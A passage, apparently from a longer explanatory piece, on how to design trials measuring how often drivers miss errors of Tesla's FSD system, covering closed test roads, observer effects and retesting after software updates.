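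Researchers should not test owners' reactions at a real drop. For the most dangerous roads, they need a closed copy with a painted edge and a flat verge. Owners who know that someone is watching will probably pay more attention than usual, so the trial will tend to underestimate m. Cameras in the owners' cars would affect their behavior less than a researcher in the passenger seat, and owners who have used the system for months will behave more naturally than new users.

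Tesla already has parts of such a trial. Its trained drivers repeated fixed routes in six European cities, and its customers drive billions of miles both manually and with FSD. But the two groups used different roads, mostly on different continents, and the customers chose when to switch the system on.

After a software update, trained testers could repeat their part within days. The owners' part would take longer, because drivers need weeks with the new version to learn how far to trust it. Testers can measure how many of its errors drivers miss only after that.
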